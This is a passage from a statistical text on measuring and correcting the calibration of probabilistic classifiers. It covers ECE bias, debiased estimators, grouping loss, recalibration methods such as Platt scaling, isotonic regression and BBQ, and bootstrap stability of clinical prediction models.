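The share of positives in a bin has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n_b). Because ECE takes absolute values, errors in different bins cannot cancel, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out that this adds an upward bias, which grows with the number of bins. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated and its predictions spread evenly from 0 to 1. With 1,000 cases and 15 bins, each bin has about 67 cases, and the observed share in the middle bin has a standard deviation of 0.06. The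 average absolute value of a normal error is √(2/π) times its standard deviation, and √(p(1 − p)) averages π/8 over evenly spread predictions. Therefore

$$E[\text{ECE}] \approx \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{\pi}{8}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}} \approx 0.31\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}.$$

| Test cases | 5 bins | 15 bins | 50 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.070 |
| 10,000 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.022 |
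| 100,000 | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0.007 |

The true calibration error is zero in every cell of this table.

The bias also depends on the classifier's accuracy. A perfectly calibrated classifier whose top predictions are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 is right 75% of the time, and one whose top predictions are spread evenly between 0.9 and 1 is right 95% of the time. With 1,000 cases and 15 bins of equal size, their expected ECEs are 0.038 and 0.020, so the more accurate classifier would look better calibrated.

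Vaicenavicius and colleagues therefore advise against comparing classifiers by ECE alone. They recommend a test called consistency resampling, which Bröcker and Smith proposed in 2007. The researcher draws new labels from the classifier's predicted probabilities, as if the classifier were calibrated, and calculates the ECE on them. After repeating this many times, she checks whether the actual ECE is unusually large compared with the simulated ones. For the two classifiers above, the simulated ECEs would have standard deviations of about 0.008 and 0.004. An ECE of 0.035 would be ordinary for the first classifier and strong evidence of miscalibration for the second.

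A classifier can fail the test even when its probabilities are good overall. Vaicenavicius and colleagues followed a small neural network as it learned to recognise handwritten digits. The versions with the best log loss on validation data quite consistently failed the test.

### Errors that cancel within a bin

Binning can also hide miscalibration. Suppose a bin contains predictions spread evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, and the class rate is 0.7 for cases with predictions below 0.5 and 0.3 for the others. The average prediction and the overall class rate are both 0.5, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though the average gap between prediction and class rate is 0.25. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) prove in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that the binned error is never larger than the true calibration error, and that for any set of bins there is a population in which the binned error is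 0 and the true error is at least 0.49.

Real calibration curves are unlikely to be that jagged, but milder cancellation seems to occur. Kumar and colleagues recalibrated an image classifier and measured its error on 25,000 photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. The root mean squared calibration error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as large with more bins. Sampling noise also grows with the number of bins, but with 25,000 cases, noise alone would not produce an increase that large until there were nearly 200 bins.

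A researcher choosing the number of bins must therefore balance cancellation against noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) finds that ECE can be too high or too low in finite samples, and that the best number of bins grows with the sample size n. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives that the number of bins should grow in proportion to n^(1/3). The bound on the total bias then shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as many cases.

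Detecting miscalibration is somewhat easier than measuring it. According to *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing* (2026), the best test for a small binned error ε has a signal-to-noise ratio of about nε²/√(2B), where n is the number of cases and B the number of bins. Four times as many bins therefore require only twice as many cases to keep the same ratio.

### Subtracting the sampling noise

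Squared gaps have a bias that the researcher can estimate and remove. Consider a bin in which every case has the prediction s and the class rate is c. The observed share ȳ equals c plus a random error, so

$$E\big[(s-\bar y)^2\big] = (s-c)^2 + \frac{c(1-c)}{n_b}.$$

The last term is the bias. Replacing c with ȳ gives a slightly low estimate of it, because the average of ȳ(1 − ȳ) is c(1 − c)(n_b − 1)/n_b. Dividing by n_b − 1 instead of n_b corrects this exactly. The debiased estimate of the squared calibration error is then

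$$\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{n}\left[(s_b-\bar y_b)^2 - \frac{\bar y_b(1-\bar y_b)}{n_b-1}\right].$$

Suppose 18 of 50 cases with a prediction of 0.30 belong to the class. The observed share is 0.36 and the squared gap is 0.0036. The correction is 0.36 × 0.64/49 = 0.0047, so the bin's estimate is −0.0011, and the data give no evidence of miscalibration. With 180 of 500 cases, the correction falls to 0.0005 and the estimate is 0.0031, which corresponds to a gap of 0.056. Negative estimates have to stay in the sum because they offset the estimates from bins where chance made the gap too large.

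Meteorologists introduced this correction in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues proved that it also reduces the number of cases needed. Without it, each bin adds a bias of order 1/n, which accumulates to B/n over B bins. After the correction, the remaining errors are as likely to be positive as negative, so they partly cancel across bins. Estimating the squared error to within a fixed percentage then takes a sample proportional to √B instead of B, ignoring logarithmic factors.

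For the perfectly calibrated classifier with evenly spread predictions, 15 bins and 1,000 cases, the uncorrected squared error averages 0.0025, as large as the squared error of a classifier whose predictions are all off by 0.05. The debiased estimate averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.001. Kumar and colleagues also compared the methods on an image classifier, using repeated samples from 7,000 test photographs. The debiased estimates were much closer than the uncorrected ones to the error measured on all 7,000, especially with small samples or 100 bins per class.

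The correction removes the bias from sampling noise but not from cancellation within bins. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) shows that the remaining bias shrinks roughly as the inverse square of the number of bins if the calibration curve has no jumps or very steep sections. The paper also shows that a suitably scaled version of the estimate is approximately normal in large samples, which makes confidence intervals possible.

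### Choosing between estimators

Researchers can now choose among many estimators of calibration error, and on real data they don't know the right answer. Gruber and Bach (2024), in *Optimizing Estimators of Squared Calibration Errors in Classification*, found a way to compare them using only labels. Take two independent cases with predictions f₁ and f₂, labels y₁ and y₂, and class rates c₁ and c₂ at those predictions. The random parts of the two labels are unrelated, so

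$$E\big[(f_1-y_1)(f_2-y_2)\big] = (f_1-c_1)(f_2-c_2).$$

Each estimator gives an estimate of the right-hand side for any pair of predictions. Gruber and Bach score these estimates by their average squared distance from the observed products on validation data, and choose the estimator with the lowest score. When both predictions have the same value, the chosen estimator estimates (f − c)², and averaging this over separate test cases gives the calibration error. In a simulation with 500 cases and five classes, the correct calibration curve had the lowest score.

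Gruber and Bach then applied the method to published image classifiers, including five tested on 10,000 small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. One estimator, which smooths the labels with a kernel density method, stood out as unreliable. For one network, the square root of its score was 0.137, compared with 0.061 for the alternatives, and its estimate of the calibration error was far from theirs. The other estimators, including the standard 15 bins, were mostly within each other's error bars, and no method was best throughout. One reason is that randomness in both labels adds the same amount to every estimator's score, and this amount is much larger than the differences between estimators. The method can therefore rule out a bad estimator more easily than pick the best one.

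### A lower bound from cross-validation

The calibration loss is also the amount by which perfect recalibration would lower the Brier score. Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, build an estimator on this idea. They fit a recalibration function g to part of the test data, then compare the scores of f and g(f) on the rest, rotating the parts so that every case serves once for evaluation. The expected difference is

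$$\text{BS}(f)-\text{BS}(g(f)) = E\big[(f-c)^2\big] - E\big[(g(f)-c)^2\big].$$

The first term on the right is the calibration loss and the second is the error of the recalibration function. An imperfect g therefore lowers the estimate, so on average it is a lower bound on the calibration loss. Ordinary ECE instead calculates the class rates and the gaps from the same cases, so noise in the rates raises the estimate. Berta and colleagues prove that no unbiased estimator exists even in the simplest setting.

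They extend the method to the absolute error with a different score, sign(g(f) − f) × (y − f). Here g only has to be on the same side of f as the true class rate. For example, the overconfident classifier from the four-group population predicts 0.1 for groups A and B, whose class rate is 0.2. If the fitted function gives 0.14, the expected estimate of the squared error among these cases is 0.1² − 0.06² = 0.0064, below the true value of 0.01. The expected estimate of the absolute error is the full 0.1, because 0.14 and 0.2 are both above 0.1. The method can also report overconfidence and underconfidence separately.

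To test the estimators, Berta and colleagues needed classifiers with known calibration errors. They took eight models on each of 22 two-class datasets and 21 datasets with more classes. For each model, they used TabICLv2, one of the pretrained networks in Ebrahim's simulations, to estimate how the real labels depended on the predictions. They treated the estimated class rates as the truth and drew new labels from those rates.

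With two classes, V-ECE had the lowest error for the squared measure, although one variant was statistically tied with it. For the absolute measure, a variant with a simpler recalibration function was slightly better than V-ECE. With more than two classes, V-ECE was the most accurate on all three measures. Most estimators that were fitted and evaluated on the same cases overestimated the two-class absolute error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for the cross-validated ones.

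But the lower bound can be far below the truth. In the typical two-class trial, V-ECE recovered 84% of the absolute calibration error but only 37% of the squared calibration error. This matters here because squared calibration error is part of the squared error from the true probabilities. The classifiers were already well calibrated, with a median true absolute calibration error of 0.012, and small errors are the hardest to estimate. The biased estimators also ranked the two-class models on each dataset by absolute calibration error better than V-ECE did. One weakness of the benchmark is that TabICLv2's class rates may be more irregular than real ones.

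### Finding grouping loss in the features

In *Beyond calibration*, Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022) look for grouping loss by splitting cases with similar predictions into regions of the feature space. The variance of the class rates between regions is a lower bound on the grouping loss, because the true probabilities may also vary within a region. Suppose a classifier predicts 0.2 for groups A and B in the four-group population. If the regions separate A from B, their class rates are 0.1 and 0.3, and the variance is 0.01, which is the full grouping loss at that prediction. If one region is three quarters A and the other is three quarters B, the rates are 0.15 and 0.25, and the variance is only 0.0025.

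Three precautions keep the estimate from being too high:

- **Separate data.** A decision tree chooses the regions using one half of the test cases, and the other half provides the class rates. Otherwise the tree would find regions whose rates differ by chance.
- **Sampling noise.** With 30 cases per region, noise would add about 0.0025 to the variance between A and B. Perez-Lebel and colleagues subtract an estimate of this, much as in the debiased calibration error.
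- **Binning.** Cases in the same bin have slightly different predictions. If a calibrated classifier's predictions spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.6 within a bin, the true probabilities have a variance of at least 0.0033 even when the grouping loss is zero. A smooth calibration curve provides the amount to subtract.

In simulations with known probabilities, the corrected bound came close to the true grouping loss when the regions were small enough, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

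Perez-Lebel and colleagues applied the method to 15 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, checking whether the confidence in the chosen class matched how often that class was correct. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on 30,000 unusual pictures, such as paintings, toys and origami, and recalibration did not remove it. One recalibrated network, ConvNeXt, was strongly overconfident in one part of the feature space and underconfident in another. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the classifiers showed little or no grouping loss. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed evidence of grouping loss on five topics absent from its training, but not on the five it had learned. A bound near zero does not prove that the grouping loss is small, because the regions may not capture the relevant differences.

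*Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a more flexible method for finding miscalibrated regions. The method estimates p(x) − f(x), the error in each prediction. A single label gives only a very noisy estimate, y − f(x), so the method averages these estimates over similar cases. A neural network learns which cases to treat as similar, and is trained to make the local averages as far from zero as possible. A penalty keeps neighbourhoods from becoming so small that the averages reproduce the noise in individual labels.

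In a simulation with three clusters of cases, the classifier's log-odds were too high by 1 in one cluster, too low by 1 in another and correct in the third. The errors nearly cancelled in the overall calibration plot. The method's estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the true errors on held-out cases.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar then tested 12 language models on four collections of questions, for 48 combinations. Their method marked regions where a model appeared overconfident or underconfident, and they used held-out labels to measure the calibration error in each. In 18 of the combinations, the error in the worse region was at least 0.06 higher than the error over all cases, and that region contained 41% of the test cases on average. A gap of 0.06 in 41% of cases adds at least 0.0015 to the average squared error. Adjusting predictions by region reduced the calibration error in both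 kinds of region, while methods that used only the predicted probability did so less consistently.

Whether grouping loss matters for a decision depends on where the true probabilities lie relative to the threshold. Suppose a doctor sees a predicted risk of 0.2 for patients in groups A and B, whose true risks are 0.1 and 0.3. With a treatment threshold of 0.35, she should treat neither group, so the grouping loss of 0.01 does not affect her decisions. With a threshold of 0.2, she should treat only group B but cannot tell the groups apart. Her average loss per patient is 0.05 times the sum of the benefit of a necessary treatment and the harm of an unnecessary one.

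*Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) derives upper and lower bounds on this cost from the class rate, the grouping loss and the threshold. It also proves that recalibrating the classifier gives the best decisions possible from its predictions alone, so only a method that uses the features again can reduce the remaining cost. In the paper's experiments with language models, the bounds identified when further training was worth more than recalibration.

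### Several labels for each case

Repeated labels for the same example let us estimate the whole squared error without choosing bins or regions. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 50 people for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test photographs. For each of about 3,000 sentence pairs, ChaosNLI has 100 judgements of whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

Suppose a case has L labels, each of which is independently positive with probability p, and let r be the share of positive labels. The share has a variance of p(1 − p)/L, so

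$$E\big[(f-r)^2\big] = (f-p)^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{L}.$$

As with the debiased calibration error, r(1 − r)/(L − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the last term. Subtracting it gives an unbiased estimate of the squared error for the case:

$$(f-r)^2 - \frac{r(1-r)}{L-1}.$$

If a classifier predicts 0.8 for a class and 35 of 50 people choose that class, the squared gap is 0.01 and the correction for sampling noise is 0.21/49 = 0.0043, so the estimated squared error is 0.0057. Averaging such estimates over many cases gives the squared error from the true probabilities, including the grouping loss.

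The correction matters most when there are few labels. In the four-group population, the classifier that predicts 0.2 for A and B and 0.6 for C and D has a true squared error of 0.01. Without the correction, the estimate would average 0.014 with 50 labels per case and 0.048 with five.

With two labels, y₁ and y₂, the formula becomes very simple. If they agree, r(1 − r) is 0 and the estimate is (f − y₁)². If they disagree, r is ½ and the estimate is (f − ½)² − ¼, which equals f(f − 1). In both cases this is

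$$(f-y_1)(f-y_2).$$

The product's average is (f − p)² because the two labels are independent given the features. Gruber and Bach use the same product for pairs of different cases, where it measures only the calibration error. With two labels for one case, it also captures the grouping loss. For L labels, the general formula averages this product over all pairs of labels.

The product from a single case is a poor estimate of the squared error. If the prediction is 0.5, the product is 0.25 when the two labels agree and −0.25 when they disagree. For the classifier with a squared error of 0.01, the standard error is about 0.0066 with 1,000 cases, and reducing it to 0.005, half the true value, takes about 1,700. The researcher can also use the same labels to estimate the noise, p(1 − p), because two labels disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and can therefore estimate what fraction of a Brier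 score a better classifier could remove.

Johnson and colleagues found a squared error of about 0.05 on repeatedly labelled photographs, which is equivalent to moving about 16 percentage points of probability from one class to another on a typical photograph. With 50 labels per photograph, sampling noise in the label shares could account for at most 0.018 of that 0.05, and for much less if people agree on most photographs.

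### What annotators' disagreement measures

Whether the share of people who choose a label equals the true class probability depends on what the label stands for. One of Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's collections records which of two answers a person preferred. If the classifier's task is to predict the choice of a randomly selected person, p(x) is the share of people who would prefer the first answer, and repeated labels estimate this share.

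A medical diagnosis is different, because a bone is either broken or not, whatever the doctors think. Suppose that 70% of doctors see a fracture in a certain kind of X-ray, but 95% of such patients turn out to have one. Measured against the doctors' votes, a classifier that correctly predicts 0.95 would get an estimated squared error of 0.25² = 0.0625, while one that predicts 0.70 would get 0. The same problem can arise with photographs, where people may be split between "cat" and "dog" on a tiny, blurred picture even though nearly all pictures with those features show cats.

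If the true outcomes are available for some cases, a researcher can test the annotators as she would test a classifier, by checking whether 70% of the cases that 70% of annotators assigned to the class belong to it. Votes that fail this test are a poor substitute for p(x), but passing it is not sufficient, because votes, like predictions, can be calibrated and still differ from p(x).

The formulas also require independent labels. This holds if the annotators for each case are drawn at random from a large pool, but it can fail if the same two people label everything. Suppose one of them always says yes to an ambiguous case and the other always says no. The average judgement is 0.5, and a classifier that predicts 0.5 matches it exactly. Yet the two-label estimate is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 every time, so collecting more cases does not help. Whenever two fixed annotators differ in their probability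 of saying yes, the estimate is too low on average by a quarter of the squared difference.

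## Correcting probabilities with a second sample

Recalibration keeps the trained classifier and learns a function g that replaces each prediction f(x) with g(f(x)). The best possible g is the calibration curve, which gives, for each prediction, the class rate c among the cases that receive it. A researcher has to estimate this curve from a second labelled sample, so she faces the problem of bias and variance again, but now with the original prediction as the only input.

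The squared error of the corrected predictions splits in the same way as that of the original ones:

$$E\big[(g(f(X))-p(X))^2\big] = \underbrace{E\big[(g(f(X))-c(X))^2\big]}_{\text{error in learning the curve}} + \underbrace{E\big[(c(X)-p(X))^2\big]}_{\text{grouping loss of } f}.$$

Only the first term depends on g. Recalibration lowers the squared error if this term is smaller than the original calibration loss. Even a perfect g does not remove the grouping loss. A one-to-one g keeps the same cases together, so the grouping loss stays the same, but a g that maps several old predictions to one new value merges groups and can raise the grouping loss.

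The overconfident classifier from the four-group population predicts 0.1 for A and B and 0.7 for C and D. Its calibration loss and grouping loss are 0.01 each. To recalibrate it, the researcher estimates the two class rates, 0.2 and 0.6, from n new cases, half in each pair. The variance of her estimates averages 0.4/n. With fewer than 40 cases, this variance exceeds the calibration loss that recalibration removes, so the predictions get worse on average. With 400 cases, the total squared error falls from 0.02 to 0.011 on average. It cannot fall below 0.01 because the grouping loss remains. Ebrahim's results with 100 and 500 patients reflect the same trade-off.

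### From one parameter to many

John Platt proposed the best-known method in 1999 for support vector machines, classifiers whose raw output is a distance from a boundary and not a probability. Platt scaling is a logistic regression with the score s as its only feature:

$$g(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ws+b)}}.$$

Platt guarded against perfect separation, which would make the slope w infinite, by replacing the labels. With N₊ positive and N₋ negative cases, he fitted the curve to the targets

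$$t_+ = \frac{N_+ + 1}{N_+ + 2}, \qquad t_- = \frac{1}{N_- + 2}$$

instead of 1 and 0. These are posterior means under a uniform prior, for N₊ positives in N₊ cases and for no positives in N₋ cases. The guard has a price when the class is rare. With 2 positives among 100 cases, the targets are 0.75 and 0.01. The fit makes the average prediction equal the average target, so the average prediction is 0.025 instead of 0.02.

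Some software applies Platt's curve directly to probabilities. Kull, Silva Filho and Flach (2017) point out in *Beta calibration* that this can make a calibrated classifier worse, because no logistic curve leaves every probability unchanged. For example, if a calibrated classifier's predictions are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best-fitting curve turns 0 into 0.07 and 0.25 into 0.21, however large the second sample is. Using the log-odds of the prediction as the score removes this problem, because w = 1 and b = 0 then leave every prediction unchanged.

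Temperature scaling keeps only the slope, written as 1/T, and divides the log-odds by T. It cannot move a prediction of 0.5, so it corrects general over- or underconfidence but not a wrong overall rate in one class. Beta calibration goes the other way and adds a parameter. It assumes that the old predictions follow one Beta distribution in the positive class and another in the negative class. The ratio of two Beta densities is a power of q times a power of 1 − q, which gives

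$$\log\frac{g(q)}{1-g(q)} = a\log q - b\log(1-q) + c.$$

With a = b this is Platt scaling on the log-odds. Unequal values let the curve bend differently near 0 and near 1.

Histogram binning, which Zadrozny and Elkan introduced in 2001, assumes no formula. It sorts the second sample by prediction, divides it into B bins of equal size, and replaces every prediction in a bin with the bin's class rate. Isotonic regression determines the bins from the data, assuming only that the class rate never falls as the prediction rises. It starts with each case in its own bin and merges neighbouring bins whenever the one with higher predictions has a lower class rate. If six cases in order of prediction have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1, the third and fourth violate the order, so both get 0.5, and the fitted values are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The zeros and ones at the ends can produce an infinite log loss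 on new cases.

The table uses the earlier approximation for the variance, k/n times p(1 − p), where k is the number of estimated quantities. It covers 1,000 cases whose true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so p(1 − p) averages 1/6.

| Method | Quantities estimated | Approximate variance | What it cannot fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | 0.0002 | a curve that moves 0.5 |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 2 | 0.0003 | a curve that bends on the log-odds scale |
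| Beta calibration | 3 | 0.0005 | a curve with several bends |
| Histogram binning, 10 bins | 10 | 0.0017 | differences within a bin |
| Isotonic regression | the data decide | depends on the curve | a curve that falls |

The bias of histogram binning is also easy to calculate here. Suppose the classifier was calibrated to begin with. Predictions within a bin of width 1/B have a variance of 1/(12B²), and giving them all the same value adds that amount as grouping loss. The total error is

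$$\frac{1}{12B^2} + \frac{B}{6n},$$

which is smallest when B is the cube root of n. With 1,000 cases, the best choice is ten bins and the error is 0.0025, about seven times the error of Platt scaling. Binning pays off only when the calibration curve has a shape that the simpler formulas miss.

### Averaging over ways of binning

Any single choice of bins is partly arbitrary. *Binary Classifier Calibration* (Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, 2014) treats the binning as an unknown with a prior and a posterior. Sorting N cases by prediction leaves N − 1 gaps between them, and each gap may or may not contain a cut, so there are 2^(N−1) possible binnings.

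The first step scores a binning by the probability that it gives to the observed labels. Each bin has an unknown class rate with a uniform prior. Averaged over that prior, the probability of a particular sequence of labels with n₁ positives and n₀ negatives is

$$\frac{n_0!\,n_1!}{(n_0+n_1+1)!}.$$

The score of a binning is the product of these factors over its bins, times a prior probability for where the cuts fall. If four cases have labels 0, 0, 1, 1 in order of prediction, then, leaving out the prior, one bin scores 2!·2!/5! = 1/30 and two bins of two cases score 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. If the labels are 0, 1, 0, 1, one bin still scores 1/30 but two bins score only 1/36. So the score favours an extra cut only when the class rates on its two sides differ enough.

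The second step assigns each bin the posterior mean of its class rate. For the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, this gives 1/4 for the lower bin when there are two bins, and 1/2 when there is only one.

The third step combines the binnings. Naeini and colleagues tried both choosing the binning with the highest score and averaging over all binnings, with weights proportional to the scores. If the two binnings above were the only candidates and had equal prior probabilities, their weights would be 10/13 and 3/13. The averaged prediction for a low case would be 4/13, or 0.31, instead of the 0.25 from the better binning alone. Averaging therefore shrinks the estimate towards the overall rate, and more strongly when the data leave the choice of bins uncertain. Listing every binning is impossible for large N, but the score is a product over bins, so an algorithm can build up the best binnings of longer and longer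 stretches of cases in about N² steps. (As published, the averaging formula uses the best score on either side of each bin where a full average needs the sum of all scores, so it is an approximation.)

A year later, Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht simplified the method in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* and named it Bayesian Binning into Quantiles, or BBQ. It considers only binnings in which every bin holds the same number of cases. The number of bins ranges from a tenth of the cube root of N to ten times the cube root, which is 1 to 100 bins for 1,000 cases. All the binnings have the same prior probability. The prior within each bin is a Beta distribution centred on the bin's midpoint, and the priors of all the bins together add only two imaginary cases. With 100 bins of ten cases, each bin gets a fiftieth of an imaginary case, so a bin with ten positives out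 of ten has an estimate above 0.999, where a uniform prior would give 0.92. Nearly all the shrinkage in BBQ therefore comes from averaging over binnings.

#### The original tests

Naeini and colleagues' 2014 tests were small. For census income data and data on 2,287 pneumonia patients, they used 600 cases to recalibrate and 600 to test. A third dataset, of heart scans, had only 80 training cases, which they also used for recalibration. In six of nine combinations of real dataset and classifier, averaging over binnings had a lower root mean squared error (the square root of the Brier score) than choosing one binning. It had the same error in two and a higher error in one. Compared with isotonic regression, averaging was better in five, equal in one and worse in three.

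The largest gains came from simulations in which the classifier was unsuitable for the data. In one, no straight line could separate the classes, so logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.25, no better than predicting 0.5 every time. Averaging over binnings lowered it to 0.087, compared with 0.094 for ordinary histogram binning and 0.20 for isotonic regression. Platt scaling left it at 0.25. The proportion of positives rose and fell as the classifier's output increased, and only the binning methods could fit that pattern.

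The 2015 test covered 30 public data sets and three classifiers. BBQ had a significantly lower ECE than every alternative. Its root mean squared error was significantly lower than that of histogram binning, Platt scaling and the uncorrected classifier, but not significantly different from that of isotonic regression.

### Later comparisons

The ECE and the Brier score disagree much more sharply in *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a larger comparison that applied 19 recalibration methods to the two-class predictions of modern and classical models. It measured how much each method lowered the Brier score on test data. This drop estimates the reduction in squared error from the true probabilities. The table gives the average reduction, with the rank in parentheses. The ranks go up to 20 because they include the uncorrected classifier.

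| Method | Classical models on tables (832 experiments) | Newer models on tables (314) | Image models (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta calibration | 0.0034 (4) | 0.0025 (3) | 0.0317 (6) |
| Platt scaling on log-odds | 0.0030 (6) | 0.0025 (2) | 0.0339 (2) |
| Temperature scaling | 0.0024 (11) | 0.0014 (11) | 0.0281 (12) |
| Isotonic regression | 0.0023 (12) | 0.0015 (10) | 0.0302 (8) |
| BBQ | 0.0010 (15) | 0.0002 (15) | 0.0069 (17) |
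| No recalibration | 0 (18) | 0 (17) | 0 (20) |
| Histogram binning, equal sizes | −0.0044 (20) | −0.0030 (20) | 0.0260 (14) |

BBQ ranked second, second and first by ECE. Berta and colleagues explain the contrast by the way binned estimates of calibration error favour binning methods and ignore the information lost when different predictions are merged into one. Averaging over binnings helped on tabular data, where BBQ beat a single set of ten bins by 0.005 and 0.003, but methods that fit a smooth curve helped more. On images, the single set of bins beat BBQ. Berta and colleagues ran every method with fixed settings, so BBQ could still do better with a stronger prior inside the bins.

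A prior of that kind may explain why another method, Venn–Abers prediction, works well. For each new case, it runs isotonic regression twice, once with the case labelled 0 and once with it labelled 1, and combines the two results p₀ and p₁ into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). Suppose the new case falls into a group of n cases with k positives, and adding it leaves the groups unchanged. Then p₀ = k/(n + 1) and p₁ = (k + 1)/(n + 1), and the formula gives (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is the isotonic regression estimate k/n with the Laplace correction. On the classical models, Venn–Abers prediction lowered log loss by 0.016 on average, while isotonic regression raised it by 0.162.

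In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) compared five methods, not including BBQ, on 21 kinds of classifier. Venn–Abers prediction lowered log loss by 14.2% on average and beta calibration by 13.7%. Platt scaling lowered it by 9.8% on average but helped in only half of the cases, and isotonic regression raised it slightly. The strongest classifiers, such as CatBoost's boosted trees, seldom benefited from any method. This may be partly because Manokhin and Grønhaug took the second sample out of the training data, so the recalibrated classifiers had learned from fewer examples. A modeller with a fixed number of labels also has to divide them between training and calibration.

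With many classes, the variance of flexible methods becomes the main difficulty. Matrix scaling applies a full linear transformation to the log-probabilities, with K(K + 1) parameters for K classes. On tabular datasets with more than two classes, Berta and colleagues found that it worsened the Brier score by 0.0004, while temperature scaling, which has one parameter, improved it by 0.0041. A version of matrix scaling that shrinks the parameters, using penalties that depend on the sample size and the number of classes, improved the score by 0.0063 and was one of the best methods.

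### A guarantee for histogram binning

Unlike the smooth curves, histogram binning has a proven limit on its calibration error that holds for any classifier and any population (Gupta and Ramdas, 2021, *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*).

Within one bin, the labels are independent draws with the bin's class rate. Hoeffding's inequality says that the share of positives among m such labels misses the true rate by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2mε²). For B bins, the probability that any of them misses is at most B times as large. Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability α and solving for ε gives

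$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2B/\alpha)}{2(\lfloor n/B\rfloor - 1)}},$$

where ⌊n/B⌋ is the number of labels per bin, rounded down. The difficulty is that the same cases determine the boundaries of the bins and supply the class rates. Gupta and Ramdas showed that, given the boundaries, the cases between two of them behave like fresh independent draws from that range of scores. The method therefore loses only the boundary cases themselves, which accounts for the −1. An earlier bound, by Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht in a second 2014 paper titled *Binary Classifier Calibration*, has a similar form but a proof that does not address this double use of the data.

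Suppose a researcher wants the estimates for all ten bins to be within 0.05 of the true class rates, with at least 90% probability. Then log(2B/α) = log 200 = 5.30, and dividing by 2 × 0.05² gives 1,060. She needs 1,061 labels per bin, or 10,610 in all. The earlier bound would require about 42,400 labels.

The requirement is conservative. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a class rate of one half, but the normal approximation suggests that about 660 labels per bin are enough even then. Another of the paper's bounds requires only 200 labels per bin to keep the expected error below 0.05, though it guarantees nothing about each bin. On records of 30,000 credit-card customers, Gupta and Ramdas found that 500 labels in ten bins kept the error within 0.1 for 90% of test cases, while the matching theorem requires 1,500. Isotonic regression and equal-width bins also did well by that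 standard, but failed when every bin had to be accurate, because some of their bins contained few cases.

The guarantee covers only calibration. With 150 labels and a single bin, the method meets a calibration error limit of 0.1 while predicting the overall rate for everybody. More bins preserve more of the classifier's information but need more labels. The last column of the table gives the typical error added by rounding to bins when the original classifier was calibrated and its predictions were evenly spread.

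| Bins | Labels per bin for a limit of 0.05 | Total labels | Typical error from rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 923 | 4,615 | 0.058 |
| 10 | 1,061 | 10,610 | 0.029 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 0.014 |

With five bins, the rounding error is larger than the calibration error that the guarantee rules out. A smooth curve would avoid the rounding error but lose the guarantee, because Gupta, Ramdas and a colleague proved earlier that only methods with a discrete set of outputs can have a useful guarantee for every population.

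## Refitting models on real data

Recalibration leaves the grouping loss in place, and when the training sample is small, much of that loss is variance. A model trained on a different sample would have predicted different risks for the same patients. A researcher can measure this variance on real data, without knowing any true probability, by fitting the same method to many samples from one population and comparing the predictions for the same case.

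Comparing predictions across refits does not reveal bias. A model that wrongly gives groups A and B one shared rate would make almost the same prediction from every large sample, because each refit would contain the same error.

Most researchers have only one sample. The bootstrap, which Bradley Efron introduced in 1979, imitates new samples by drawing n cases from the original n with replacement, so some cases appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. The refitted models vary around the original roughly as the original would vary across new samples. This approximation fails when the sample contains very little information. If a group of ten cases contains no positives, no bootstrap sample has any in that group either. Every refit therefore gives the group a probability of 0, whereas the posterior under a uniform prior has a mean of 0.083 and a standard deviation of 0.077.

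### How far one patient's risk moves

In *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins (2023) first fitted 1,000 models, each to 100 simulated patients. They used the lasso, a penalised regression that can drop predictors. Only one of the 11 candidate predictors mattered. For a patient with a true risk of 0.5, the estimates ranged from 0.14 to 0.85. With 5,000 patients per model, the estimates were within about 0.1 of the true risk.

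Riley and Collins applied the bootstrap to the 40,830 heart-attack patients whose records Sadatsafavi and Riley also used. Each refit has to repeat every step of the original modelling, including the choice of predictors and penalties, because those choices also depend on the sample. They recommend at least 200 refits. For each patient, they averaged the absolute difference between each refitted prediction and the original one. The table gives the average of this difference over all patients, with examples of how widely the refitted predictions ranged.

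| Patients (deaths) | Candidate predictors | Method | Average shift | Example: original risk and range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 (2,851) | 7 | Logistic regression | 0.003 | – |
| 300 (21) | 7 | Logistic regression | 0.030 | 0.5: 0.1 to 0.8 |
| 752 (53) | 7 | Lasso | 0.019 | 0.4: 0.2 to 0.6 |
| 752 (53) | 7 and 20 of pure noise | Logistic regression | 0.038 | 0.3: 0.05 to 0.7 |
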